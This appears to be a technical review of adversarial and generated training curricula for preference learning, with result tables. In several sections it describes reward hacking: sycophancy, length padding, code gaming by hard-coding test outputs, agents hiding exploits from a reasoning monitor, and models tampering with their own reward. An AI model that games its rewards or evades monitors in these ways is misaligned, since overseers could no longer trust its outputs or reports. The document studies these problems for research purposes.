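Ye and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google, released in 2024. For each of Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, one version of GPT-4 compared the trained model's response with that of an older version of GPT-4. The table shows the win rates after a first round of ordinary training on 10,000 prompts, and after a second round with either eva's prompts or another 10,000 from the original, mostly human-written dataset. SPPO, SimPO and ORPO are alternatives to DPO.

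| Method | First round | Second round, eva | Second round, new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

In both the abstract and the tables, the win rate with DPO rises from 51.6% to 60.1%, a gain of 8.5 points (the main text gives 10.6%). But the 60.1% also reflects a second round of training, and a second round with new human prompts added 8.2 points, so eva's own advantage was only 0.3 points. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 2 points. The advantage was larger with the other methods, especially SimPO. For DPO, the result is stronger evidence that generated prompts can replace new human ones than that they are better.

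The abstract's other main result is a rise from 52.6% to 62.4% with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt. The tables also show these figures, but the eva policy had trained on three times as many prompts as the policy that scored 52.6%. With equal numbers of prompts, eva reached 57.3%, a gain of 4.7 points. Ordinary RLOO reached 62.7% with six times the original number of human prompts, so eva came close to that result with half as many training prompts and a sixth as many human ones.

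The gains were less consistent elsewhere. With DPO, eva barely changed the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 55.01% to 55.35%. With RLOO and three times the prompts, the rate rose from 54.23% to 61.04%. Further rounds with DPO raised the Arena-Hard result from 60.1% to 62.0% and then 62.2%, compared with 61.2% for continued training on new human prompts. When Ye and colleagues used 20,000 prompts per round, ordinary DPO fell from 53.2% to 46.8% after the first round, while eva rose to 61.4%. They suggest that a policy may lose some of its ability to learn during repeated training, and that fresh, well-chosen prompts may counteract this.

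### The curriculum that emerges

Ye and colleagues had a Gemini 1.5 model rate the complexity and quality of the original prompts and eva's rewrites from 1 to 5. Average complexity rose from 2.90 in the original dataset to 3.84, 3.92 and 3.98 over three rounds, and average quality rose from 3.18 to 3.73. Nearly 90% of the increase in complexity came in the first round. Many of the rewriting instructions ask for a more complex prompt, so the increase doesn't show that eva adapted to the policy.

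The change in topics is stronger evidence. The share of mathematics and programming prompts grew over the rounds, although eva has no rule that favours them. In the original dataset, the category with the lowest average reward also had the largest gap between responses, which would lead the creator to choose it more often. A judge's ratings of the policy's programming, mathematics and reasoning answers also improved gradually on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, but the policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems stayed nearly the same after a round of eva with DPO (24.56% before and 24.26% after).

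The prompts within a batch are not ordered from easy to hard. Ye and colleagues found that generating prompts mattered more than choosing them. When they trained on the most informative prompts without rewriting them, the win rate was 55.3%, almost 5 points below the full method.

### A fixed reward model

eva holds the reward model fixed throughout. Its generated prompts train the policy, and nothing in the loop corrects the reward model. Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as an oracle, meaning that they assume its scores are right, and leave training it alongside the policy to future work. They note that the new prompts may be out of distribution, which would make such training necessary.

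A developer couldn't reuse eva's pairs to train the reward model further, because the reward model labelled them. It already scores the preferred response in each pair higher, so more training would reinforce its existing ranking, including any mistakes. In the meaningless-prompt example, it would strengthen the preference for length. The prompts would need new labels from people, a checker or an independent model. Even then, many might give the reward model no new information, because eva selects prompts on which the policy is inconsistent.

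### Questions without known answers

While eva starts with prompts that people wrote, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) starts with only an instruction that names a topic, such as algebra word problems. The same language model writes questions as the proposer and answers them as the solver. Unlike eva's creator, the proposer is trained by reinforcement learning.

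The proposer can't supply a trustworthy answer, because it has the same weaknesses as the solver. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver therefore answers each question four times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. It earns 0 if all four agree, which suggests the question is too easy, or if all four differ, which suggests it is too hard.

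Suppose the solver gives one particular answer with probability p, and its other answers are all different. The proposer's chance of a reward is then

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

This is about 5% when p is 0.1, 63% when p is 0.5 and 34% when p is 0.9. The proposer therefore does best with questions the solver answers inconsistently, much as eva favours prompts with both good and bad responses. For programming, the proposer also writes five tests for each problem and earns a reward if the solver's program passes some but not all of them.

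Chen and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters, raising accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 79.1% to 94.8%, on linear equations from 44.0% to 60.0%, and on programming problems from 32.0% to 39.1%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the best test result during training from each of three runs. Much of the gain on equations may have come from learning the required answer format, since rewarding the format alone raised accuracy to 55.3%.

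Updating the proposer was only slightly better than never changing it. With a proposer that never changed, the solver reached 93.4% on multiplication, 56.3% on equations and 34.3% on programming. The difference on multiplication is within the variation between runs. Programming shows the largest difference, but updating the proposer every ten steps instead of every five gave 32.4% on programming, which is lower than with no updates. Generating questions clearly helped, but there is weaker evidence that the questions also needed to adapt to the solver.

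The questions did get more complicated. An early one was 563 + 247 − 189, and after 20 training steps the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver dropped the fraction from 384 ÷ 104 and answered 235, when the correct answer is about 235.69. If the solver makes this mistake in most of its attempts, majority voting treats 235 as correct, and training rewards it and penalises the right answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce consistent errors, and that nothing checks whether the generated questions are reasonable.

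### Prompts that test safety

Rewarding a generator for making the policy fail is less of a problem when every prompt has an acceptable response. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with preference pairs in which one response is safer than the other. A generator rewrites the prompt to make the policy more likely to prefer the less safe response, and the policy then trains to prefer the safer one. Both models learn through DPO, and the process repeats with the updated models. As long as the rewritten prompt keeps the meaning of the original, the safer response is still a valid answer and the label stays correct.

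The generator's reward comes from the probabilities that the policy gives to the two responses, without a separate reward model. Under DPO the policy is also an implicit reward model, so this method comes closer than eva to generating adversarial pairs. The prompt is new, the label comes from existing data, and the same model ranks the pair wrongly and then trains on it. According to an automatic safety classifier, the share of harmful responses fell from 5.88% to 0.43%, compared with 2.12% for ordinary DPO. The policy's MT-Bench score dropped slightly, from 6.78 to 6.59. Wang and colleagues rely on existing pairs with a clear difference in safety, which would be harder to find for qualities such as style or depth.

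### Changing the tasks or changing the criteria

More recent methods extend these games to open-ended tasks by scoring responses with rubrics (lists of criteria). *SCOPE* (2026) starts three roles from the same language model and trains two of them. A challenger searches through documents and writes tasks near the limit of the solver's ability. The solver learns to write answers that score well on the rubrics. Its reward falls once an answer exceeds a certain length, which limits the padding that rubrics might encourage.

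*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (October 2026) updates the grading criteria instead of the tasks. It trains an 8-billion-parameter model alternately as the policy and as the rubric generator, so the standard for a good response can change as the policy improves. This is closer to updating the reward model, but the judge that applies the rubrics is a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the prompts come from a fixed set of about 271,000. A new rubric can therefore make the judge check for a fault it had not been checking for, but it can't help if the judge is unable to detect that fault.

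## What goes wrong when the curriculum is adversarial?

In an adversarial curriculum, a model can often raise its reward by exploiting another model's mistakes instead of doing its task better. The policy can exploit the reward model, and the generator can exploit whatever checks that its examples are bad. The models may also come to share a mistake, which the scores inside the training loop won't show.

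### Over-optimizing against one reward model

Policies exploit reward models in ordinary RLHF too, and researchers have measured the failure most closely there. In their 2022 experiments with a gold reward, Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that relates the gold reward to the policy's distance from its starting point. They defined this distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence. One method of optimization was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The gold reward then followed

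d(α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d).

The starting policy's average gold reward is set to zero. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the formula shows how sampling more responses affects the gold reward. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

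| Responses per prompt | KL divergence | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 148 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and its maximum is α²/(4β), or 1. A developer who samples 150 times as many responses as at the peak loses a quarter of that gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs with up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

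Part of the problem is noise. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point better, because half of its advantage is luck. Such noise slows improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to out-of-distribution responses. They interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness. An adversarial curriculum aims for a similar effect by training the reward model on responses that the policy would otherwise exploit.

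The KL penalty didn't help much in these experiments. At a given KL distance, the gold reward was the same with and without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

A better remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 7.4, reinforcement learning ends with a gold reward of about zero using one reward model and about 5.1 using four in succession. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes each new reward model is as reliable for the changed policy as the first was for the original.

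Later experiments support the direction of this estimate. In simulations with a gold reward, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds. The formula also predicts diminishing returns, with a fourth round adding less than half as much as a second. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most robust choice, but it left less room for optimization.

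Aouad and colleagues note that researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. The shape of the decline also depends on what the policy exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares three exploits. When the policy exploited a preference for length, quality peaked early and then fell. With sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, reward and quality rose together for a long time before diverging. With code gaming, such as writing the expected test results into a program, quality collapsed below its starting level soon after the exploit emerged. A smooth curve fitted to early training could easily fail to predict such a collapse.

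### When the generator exploits the certifier

Every adversarial pair needs a certifier, which is whatever the method uses to decide which response is better. Adv-RM uses a second reward model, and the prover-verifier game uses the known answer.

A search can't find errors that the target and the certifier share, just as Adv-RM can't find errors that its two reward models share. Beigi and colleagues argue that such errors limit Adv-RM in practice. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Adv-RM reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 47.6%, still above the starting policy's 34.1%. This result fits their argument, but they didn't measure how often the two reward models made the same mistake.

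A certifier that underrates good responses can do more damage, because the loop teaches the reward model to reject them. Suppose Adv-RM's second reward model scores answers with analogies too low. A correct answer that compares the Moon to a ball beside a lamp scores 1.0 with the target and −1.5 with the second model. With a weight of 10 on the second model's score, the generator's objective is 1 + 15 = 16, the same as for the polished answer about the Earth's shadow in the earlier example. Because the objective rewards the certifier's errors as much as the target's, training pushes the generator toward responses that trigger either kind.

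Suppose that a round produces 1,000 adversarial pairs, all with a margin of −3, and that 10% have the wrong label. Each of the 100 mislabeled pairs pushes the reward model in the wrong direction as strongly as each of the 900 correct pairs pushes it in the right one. Together, the mislabeled pairs have about as much influence as 2,000 easy pairs. If they have little in common, their effects may partly cancel. But a generator that has found a weakness in the certifier will tend to keep exploiting it, so all 100 might train the reward model to give analogies lower scores.

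The wrong pairs' share of the total weight also grows during training. Once the 900 correct pairs reach a margin of 3, their combined weight is about 43. If the wrong pairs are still at −3, their combined weight is about 95, more than two-thirds of the total.

The share of wrong labels may even grow as the curriculum succeeds. In a hypothetical search through 100,000 highly scored responses, 1,000 are bad. A certifier that catches every bad response but also flags 1% of the good ones produces 1,000 correct pairs and 990 wrong ones. If retraining reduces the number of bad responses to 100 in 100,000, the same certifier produces 100 correct pairs and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the new pairs are wrong. The human checks of Adv-RM's labels don't rule this out, because they covered attacks on existing reward models, not on models already trained against such attacks.

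In a related case, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* that an attack policy trained only on an automatic judge's scores could earn high rewards while straying from its assigned task.

The most direct remedy is for people to check a random sample of pairs in every round. If they check 100 pairs and the true error rate is 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, which is small enough for them to notice a certifier getting much worse. Where known answers exist, using them avoids most of the problem. Elsewhere, developers can choose a certifier with different training data and mix a small number of adversarial pairs into a much larger ordinary dataset, as Adv-RM does.

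### Drifting into a shared error

A shared error can also develop during training. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that a policy and its evaluator may adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. Suppose a language model labels the new pairs in every round and slightly favours confident wording. The reward model learns this preference, and the policy starts to write more confidently. In the next round, the labelling model compares mostly confident answers and again favours the more confident ones. The reward model's predictions match these labels, so its accuracy on new pairs stays high while the answers get worse.

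Updating the evaluator can also make an exploit harder to see. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor that read coding agents' written reasoning was good at detecting reward hacking. When the monitor became part of the training reward, the agents could learn to keep the exploit out of their reasoning while still using it.

The survey's main remedy is preference data from outside the loop. As evidence, Wang and colleagues cite URPO, a method that combines the policy and reward model. The model's self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. They also recommend adversarial competition, citing APO. But APO is weak evidence for competition alone, since it also relied on human pairs and failed when it kept updating the same reward model.

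Outside data may not be enough either. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in video generation. When the researchers trained a generator against a fixed reward model, the reward rose while a measure of motion in the videos fell from 68 to 28. They then retrained the reward model continually on the generator's latest videos and on pairs of good and bad real videos. The bad real videos discourage the reward model from learning to tell real videos from generated ones, a shortcut much like the one with golden answers.

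In a version without restrictions on the generator, the motion score still fell from 90 after 300 steps to 19 after 750. The full method limited the generator's target to the score of a matching real video and kept the internal features of its videos close to those of real ones. With the full method, the motion score was 87 after 600 steps. The two versions differed in the generator's objective, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the real pairs. It does suggest that a developer may need to restrict the generator as well as ground the reward model. However, a video generator can make tiny continuous changes that a language model can't, so it may exploit a reward model much faster than a language model would.

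### Collapse in self-play

When a model writes its own tasks, the tasks can become useless. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated whether filtering the tasks or improving the reward does more to prevent this. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model as both a proposer, which wrote short Python programs with inputs, and a solver, which predicted the programs' outputs. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often.

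The solver's reward depended either on the program's true output or on agreement, the share of its 16 answers that matched the one being scored. The proposer's reward compared the solver's answers either with the true output or with the proposer's own prediction. The filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and gave the same output twice. To rule out peculiarities of Python as an explanation, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always produce a single integer.

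| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own prediction | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Own prediction | 0.6% | 58% |
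| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Own prediction | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the filter improved and every run without it collapsed. With the agreement reward and no filter, the solver agreed almost completely on wrong answers within about 200 steps. Agreement was easiest on ambiguous programs, so the worst training material earned the highest rewards. A reward based on the true output failed because the training pool filled with programs whose output depended on chance or formatting, so the "true" output was no longer a useful guide.

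Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that none of the rewards they tested is enough without one. The second conclusion holds only for Python. In the artificial language, the solver stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter as long as its reward used the true output. They explain that programs in this language can't produce ambiguous outputs, so the filter isn't needed to remove them. The improvements with the filter are less certain in the artificial language because the test had 150 problems and each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, but the fall to 18% is much too large to be due to chance.

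Surprisingly, a better-informed proposer could speed up the collapse. In Python, with the agreement reward and no filter, the solver reached its false consensus sooner when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge. But in the artificial language, the run with the better-informed proposer finished at 38% and the other at 18%, so the effect may not be general.

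They also let some invalid programs through the filter. Admitting 5% of them raised the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python tasks barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% were admitted, but only 0.4% when 40% were. A developer watching only the average over several kinds of coding task would have missed this drop, because the average remained slightly above its starting level.

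The strict filter gave the best results in these tests, but learning eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, partly because few were still suitably difficult for the solver. Relaxing the filter didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

These findings apply only partly to preferences. The nearest equivalent of the filter would reject unanswerable prompts and pairs with doubtful labels. Running a program twice is a fixed test, but a filter for open-ended prompts would usually be a learned model, which the generator could exploit like any other certifier. Filtering prompts is also unlikely to be enough when the reward is a learned prediction of preference. Gao and colleagues trained their policies on ordinary instructions, and the policies still exploited the reward model. The warning signs should apply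 better, since developers can compare the training reward with an independent measure and test separately on the kinds of prompt the generator is producing.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), the method of Beigi and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a second model to detect when a policy is exploiting it. An attacking policy, called the Hacker, maximises

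reward model's score + λ · log A,

minus a KL penalty, where A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuinely good. With λ = 0.5, the Hacker loses about 0.05 if A is 0.9 and about 1.15 if A is 0.1. It therefore looks for highly scored responses that the auditor fails to flag.

The auditor receives the reward model's internal activations instead of the response itself. These activations are a list of about 4,000 numbers from which the last layer calculates the score. Two responses can have the same score but very different activations, so the activations may reveal an exploit that can't be detected from the score.

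The auditor learns from preferred responses in the original data and from the Hacker's exploits. Since some highly scored Hacker responses are simply good, Beigi and colleagues select likely exploits with the formula

(1 − C) · G.

G is the Hacker's score minus the preferred response's score, divided by the absolute difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. C measures how closely the change in activations from the rejected response to the Hacker's matches the direction of the change from the rejected response to the preferred one. Suppose the preferred response scores 2, the rejected one −1 and the Hacker's 5. G is then 3/3, or 1. If C is 0.9, the result is 0.1, because the Hacker's response resembles an ordinary improvement. If C is 0.2, the result is 0.8, which suggests an exploit.

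The final policy gamed 27.9% of coding tasks when Beigi and colleagues treated Hacker responses as exploits without filtering them, and 18.4% when they used the filter. The difference supports the concern about wrong labels in adversarial data, although here the labels trained an auditor, not a reward model.

The two models need to stay fairly evenly matched. After a warm-up period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is succeeding, and it also sees stored examples of old exploits that are still hard for it. Cutting the store from 1,000 examples to 250 raised the final rate of code gaming to 25.0%.

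Once the auditor is ready, a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ, where γ is 2 or 3. In a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, A averaged 0.89 for the genuine responses and 0.21 for the exploits. With γ = 2, a score of 0.9 would fall to about 0.71 for a genuine response with average A and 0.04 for an exploit with average A. The scores have to be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

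The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The sycophancy and helpfulness results come from one experiment, the length results from another, and the results for code gaming and the share of programs passing held-out tests from a third.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Programs passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
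| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA removed most of the sycophancy that ordinary training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The KL penalty reduced both sycophancy and helpfulness, probably because it restricts good and bad changes alike.

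The retrained reward model is the closest of these to an adversarial curriculum, because it learned from the Hacker's responses through ordinary preference training. It achieved about 79% of ARA's reduction in sycophancy and 64% of its reduction in code gaming, but it was less helpful. Beigi and colleagues argue that a policy can eventually evade a reward model retrained once, while the auditor checks every response. The auditor is also frozen by then, but they expect it to remain effective because it has faced a Hacker trained to evade it. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the auditor would withstand a stronger policy or longer training.

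The auditor's accuracy is also unclear. For highly scored responses, the paper reports error rates of 4% to 9%. Elsewhere, it reports a 79% to 84% chance, depending on the type of exploit, that the auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit. Error rates that low would imply a chance of at least 85% on the same responses, so the figures must come from different tests. The auditor seems less reliable on some responses than on others.

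ARA generates exploits that become harder for the auditor to detect, but it neither updates the reward model nor orders preference pairs by difficulty. Adding it to an adversarial curriculum would be difficult because each retraining of the reward model changes its activations, so the auditor would probably need retraining too. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that ARA may miss faults in the preference data itself. If labellers consistently preferred flattery, flattering responses would look like ordinary improvements.

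### Exploits that spread to other tasks

Training a model to find exploits may also change its behavior on other tasks. Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only on code gaming, and its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy likewise raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

The Hacker may have learned a general tendency to pursue the score instead of the task. But the sycophancy test measures whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a model damaged by heavy optimization might also abandon correct answers more easily. Training another model for as long on coding tasks without exploits would help separate these explanations, but Beigi and colleagues report no such control.

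Earlier work makes the first explanation more plausible. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Denison and colleagues that trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to exploit in serious ways. Success in the early tasks made later exploitation more likely, and some models tampered with their own reward without having been trained to do so. An adversarial generator may progress similarly as its target improves. This is a reason to keep the generator separate from the policy that people will use, as Adv-RM and ARA do. In games like APO, the policy is also the generator, so anything it learns about exploiting the reward model stays in the final product unless later training removes it.

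Defences also transfer to other tasks, but unevenly. With an auditor trained only on sycophancy, average response length fell from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as short as with an auditor trained on length. The same auditor reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. A developer therefore can't rely on an auditor to catch exploits that differ greatly from those in its training.

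## How are curricula built by hand, and do they help?

Designers build a curriculum by hand either by having a language model write responses of deliberately different quality or by sorting existing pairs. Such a curriculum has no generator that could exploit a certifier, but its pairs can't adapt to the learner's new mistakes.

### Building pairs at set levels of difficulty

Lin and colleagues take the first approach in Curriculum-RLAIF, which appeared in the Findings of ACL in 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a version of RLHF in which a language model labels the pairs. Because scoring the difficulty of every pair is expensive, they control it when they create the responses. The model that will become the policy answers some prompts with an added instruction to respond well or badly (guided responses), and others without one (unguided responses). For the question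 about the Moon, it might write these four answers:

- **Guided to be good:** "The Sun lights half of the Moon, and we see more or less of that half as the Moon orbits the Earth."
- **Guided to be bad:** "The Moon changes shape because it feels like it."
- **Unguided, A:** "The angle between the Sun, the Earth and the Moon changes over the month, so we see different amounts of the lit side."
- **Unguided, B:** "The phases depend on where the Moon is in its orbit."

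The table shows how these answers form one pair for each stage. In practice, each stage uses a different quarter of the prompts.

| Stage | Kind of pair | Preferred | Rejected | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrastive | Guided to be good | Guided to be bad | The instructions |
| 2 | Bridging | Unguided, B | Guided to be bad | The instructions |
| 3 | Bridging | Guided to be good | Unguided, B | The instructions |
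| 4 | Random | Unguided, A | Unguided, B | A 70-billion-parameter language model |

Only the last stage needs a labeller. The labelling model first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, and it processes them in both orders so that their position doesn't affect the choice. The reward model trains on the four stages in turn with the usual ranking loss, and the policy then trains against the finished reward model. Curriculum-RLAIF uses generated pairs in easy-to-hard order, but it doesn't update the reward model as the policy changes.

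In the first three stages, the labels are correct only if the model follows its instructions well enough. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the bridging pairs, and it preferred the supposedly worse response in 1.2% to 15.4% of cases, depending on the model and task. The highest rate was for a 2-billion-parameter model instructed to give more helpful answers than its unguided ones. GPT-4o rated another 8.8% of those pairs as ties, so about a quarter of the labels were wrong or arbitrary. For a 32-billion-parameter model on the same task, 3.4% of the labels were reversed and 2.8% of the pairs were ties.

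These errors are also systematic. Responses guided to be good are always labelled as preferred and those guided to be bad as rejected, so the reward model can reduce its loss by recognising text written under either instruction. Golden answers in APO allow the same shortcut. The random pairs in the last stage do not, since neither response was written under such an instruction.

### Does the order matter?

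Lin and colleagues tested the method on three fairly old models, Gemma-1-2B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. The tasks were giving harmless responses, giving helpful responses and summarizing Reddit posts. For each task, GPT-4o compared the trained policy's responses with the base model's on 1,000 randomly chosen examples.

To test whether the order mattered, they trained reward models on the same four kinds of pair with the stages shuffled or reversed. They also tried two other curricula. One gradually replaced contrastive pairs with random ones and left out the bridging pairs. For the other, the model rewrote each unguided answer into a better and a worse version, and they used only pairs drawn from those three answers. The table shows win rates over the base model for LLaMA-3-8B.

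| Training of the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned order | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Stages shuffled | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Stages reversed | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Contrastive to random, no bridging pairs | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Rewritten answers | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Conventional RLAIF, random pairs only | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The standard error from 1,000 comparisons is about 1 percentage point, and the win rates for the planned order varied by 1 to 3 points between runs. The losses from shuffling (7 to 8 points) and reversing (11 to 13 points) are therefore too large to be noise alone. The planned order also did best with the other two models, although for the 32-billion-parameter model the reversed order was only slightly worse than the shuffled one. When the stages were shuffled, the constructed pairs did no better than the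 random pairs of conventional RLAIF.

It's less clear that the benefit comes from starting with easy pairs. The reward model may instead be more influenced by the pairs it sees last. The planned order ends with random pairs, which are the most relevant because they compare the kind of response the policy will write and their labels don't depend on instructions. The reversed order ends with contrastive pairs, where the shortcut works best.

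That can't be the whole explanation, because the curriculum without bridging pairs also ended with random pairs and did noticeably worse than the planned order. But the shuffled version only reordered whole stages, so the reward model still trained on one kind of pair at a time. Mixing all four kinds in every batch would show how much of the drop in performance came from poorly ordered stages and how much the planned order improves on ordinary training with the same data.

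The reward models also improved. On human-labelled pairs, the 8-billion-parameter reward model reached accuracies of 77%, 81% and 89% on the three tasks, compared with 71%, 76% and 82% for conventional RLAIF. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o, which rates policies too generously when their outputs match its own preferences.

### Giving rival curricula the same pairs

Lin and colleagues compared their method with three curricula that score the difficulty of each pair using the reward model in training, an outside reward model or the implicit reward from DPO. They ran each of these curricula once on random pairs alone and once on the constructed mixture, with the same total number of pairs. The table gives the win rates for LLaMA-3-8B on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization, in that order.

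| How the curriculum orders pairs | Random pairs only | Constructed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model in training | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Outside reward model | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Implicit reward from DPO | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Curriculum-RLAIF | – | 0.93 / 0.95 / 0.92 |

The middle column shows the effect of ordering alone, because conventional RLAIF also trained on random pairs but didn't sort them. Averaged over all three models and tasks, sorting with the reward model in training raised the win rate by 2.9 points. Sorting with the outside reward model raised it by only 1.1 points, and lowered it in four of the nine cases. Ordering by difficulty can therefore help without constructed pairs, but the gain is modest and depends on how difficulty is measured.

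The constructed mixture raised the competing methods' win rates by about 2.5 points on average. With this mixture, the curriculum that uses the reward model in training came within 0.7 points of Curriculum-RLAIF, averaged over the nine cases, and beat it on summarization with LLaMA-3-8B. The average difference is too small to show that ordering the data by fixed stages works better than ordering it by measured difficulty.

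Curriculum-RLAIF has the advantage of taking less work, since it doesn't score the difficulty of any pairs. Its stages also overlap a lot in difficulty, whereas those of its closest rival hardly do. Lin and colleagues suggest that some variety within each stage may help the reward model generalize, so very precise sorting may be unnecessary.

### Sorting existing pairs for DPO

Many preference datasets contain several rated responses to each prompt. Curri-DPO (Pattnaik et al., 2024) forms several pairs from these responses and trains on them from easy to hard, starting with the pairs whose ratings differ most. After each stage, the current policy becomes the reference model that DPO uses in the next stage. The pairs still come from a fixed collection.

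*2D-Curri-DPO* (Li and Zhang, 2025) uses the grid described earlier, with three levels each of prompt complexity and score gap, and trains on its nine cells in turn. The 2026 version, the dual-difficulty paper, compares four paths through this grid.

In the table, the first number in each cell's label is the prompt's complexity and the second is how close the two responses are. Cell 3-1, for example, contains complex prompts with clearly different responses. The results are win rates on Arena-Hard for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on OpenAssistant.

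| Order | Start of the path | UltraFeedback | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By prompt complexity, then closeness | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 2-1 | 39.2% | 34.5% |
| By closeness, then prompt complexity | 1-1, 2-1, 3-1, 1-2 | 38.8% | 34.0% |
| Diagonal, simpler prompts first in ties | 1-1, 1-2, 2-1, 1-3 | 40.5% | 36.2% |
| Diagonal, clearer pairs first in ties | 1-1, 2-1, 1-2, 3-1 | 41.2% | 35.8% |
| Closeness only | – | 38.5% | 33.2% |
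| Prompt complexity only | – | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Same stages, pairs assigned at random | – | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | – | 35.2% | 30.5% |

The random stages make this a cleaner test of ordering than shuffling the stages of Curriculum-RLAIF. Training on random stages used the same procedure, including the rule for updating DPO's starting point, but did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so dividing the data into stages doesn't explain the gains. On UltraFeedback, sorting by closeness alone added 4.0 points over random stages, and the best diagonal path added 6.7.

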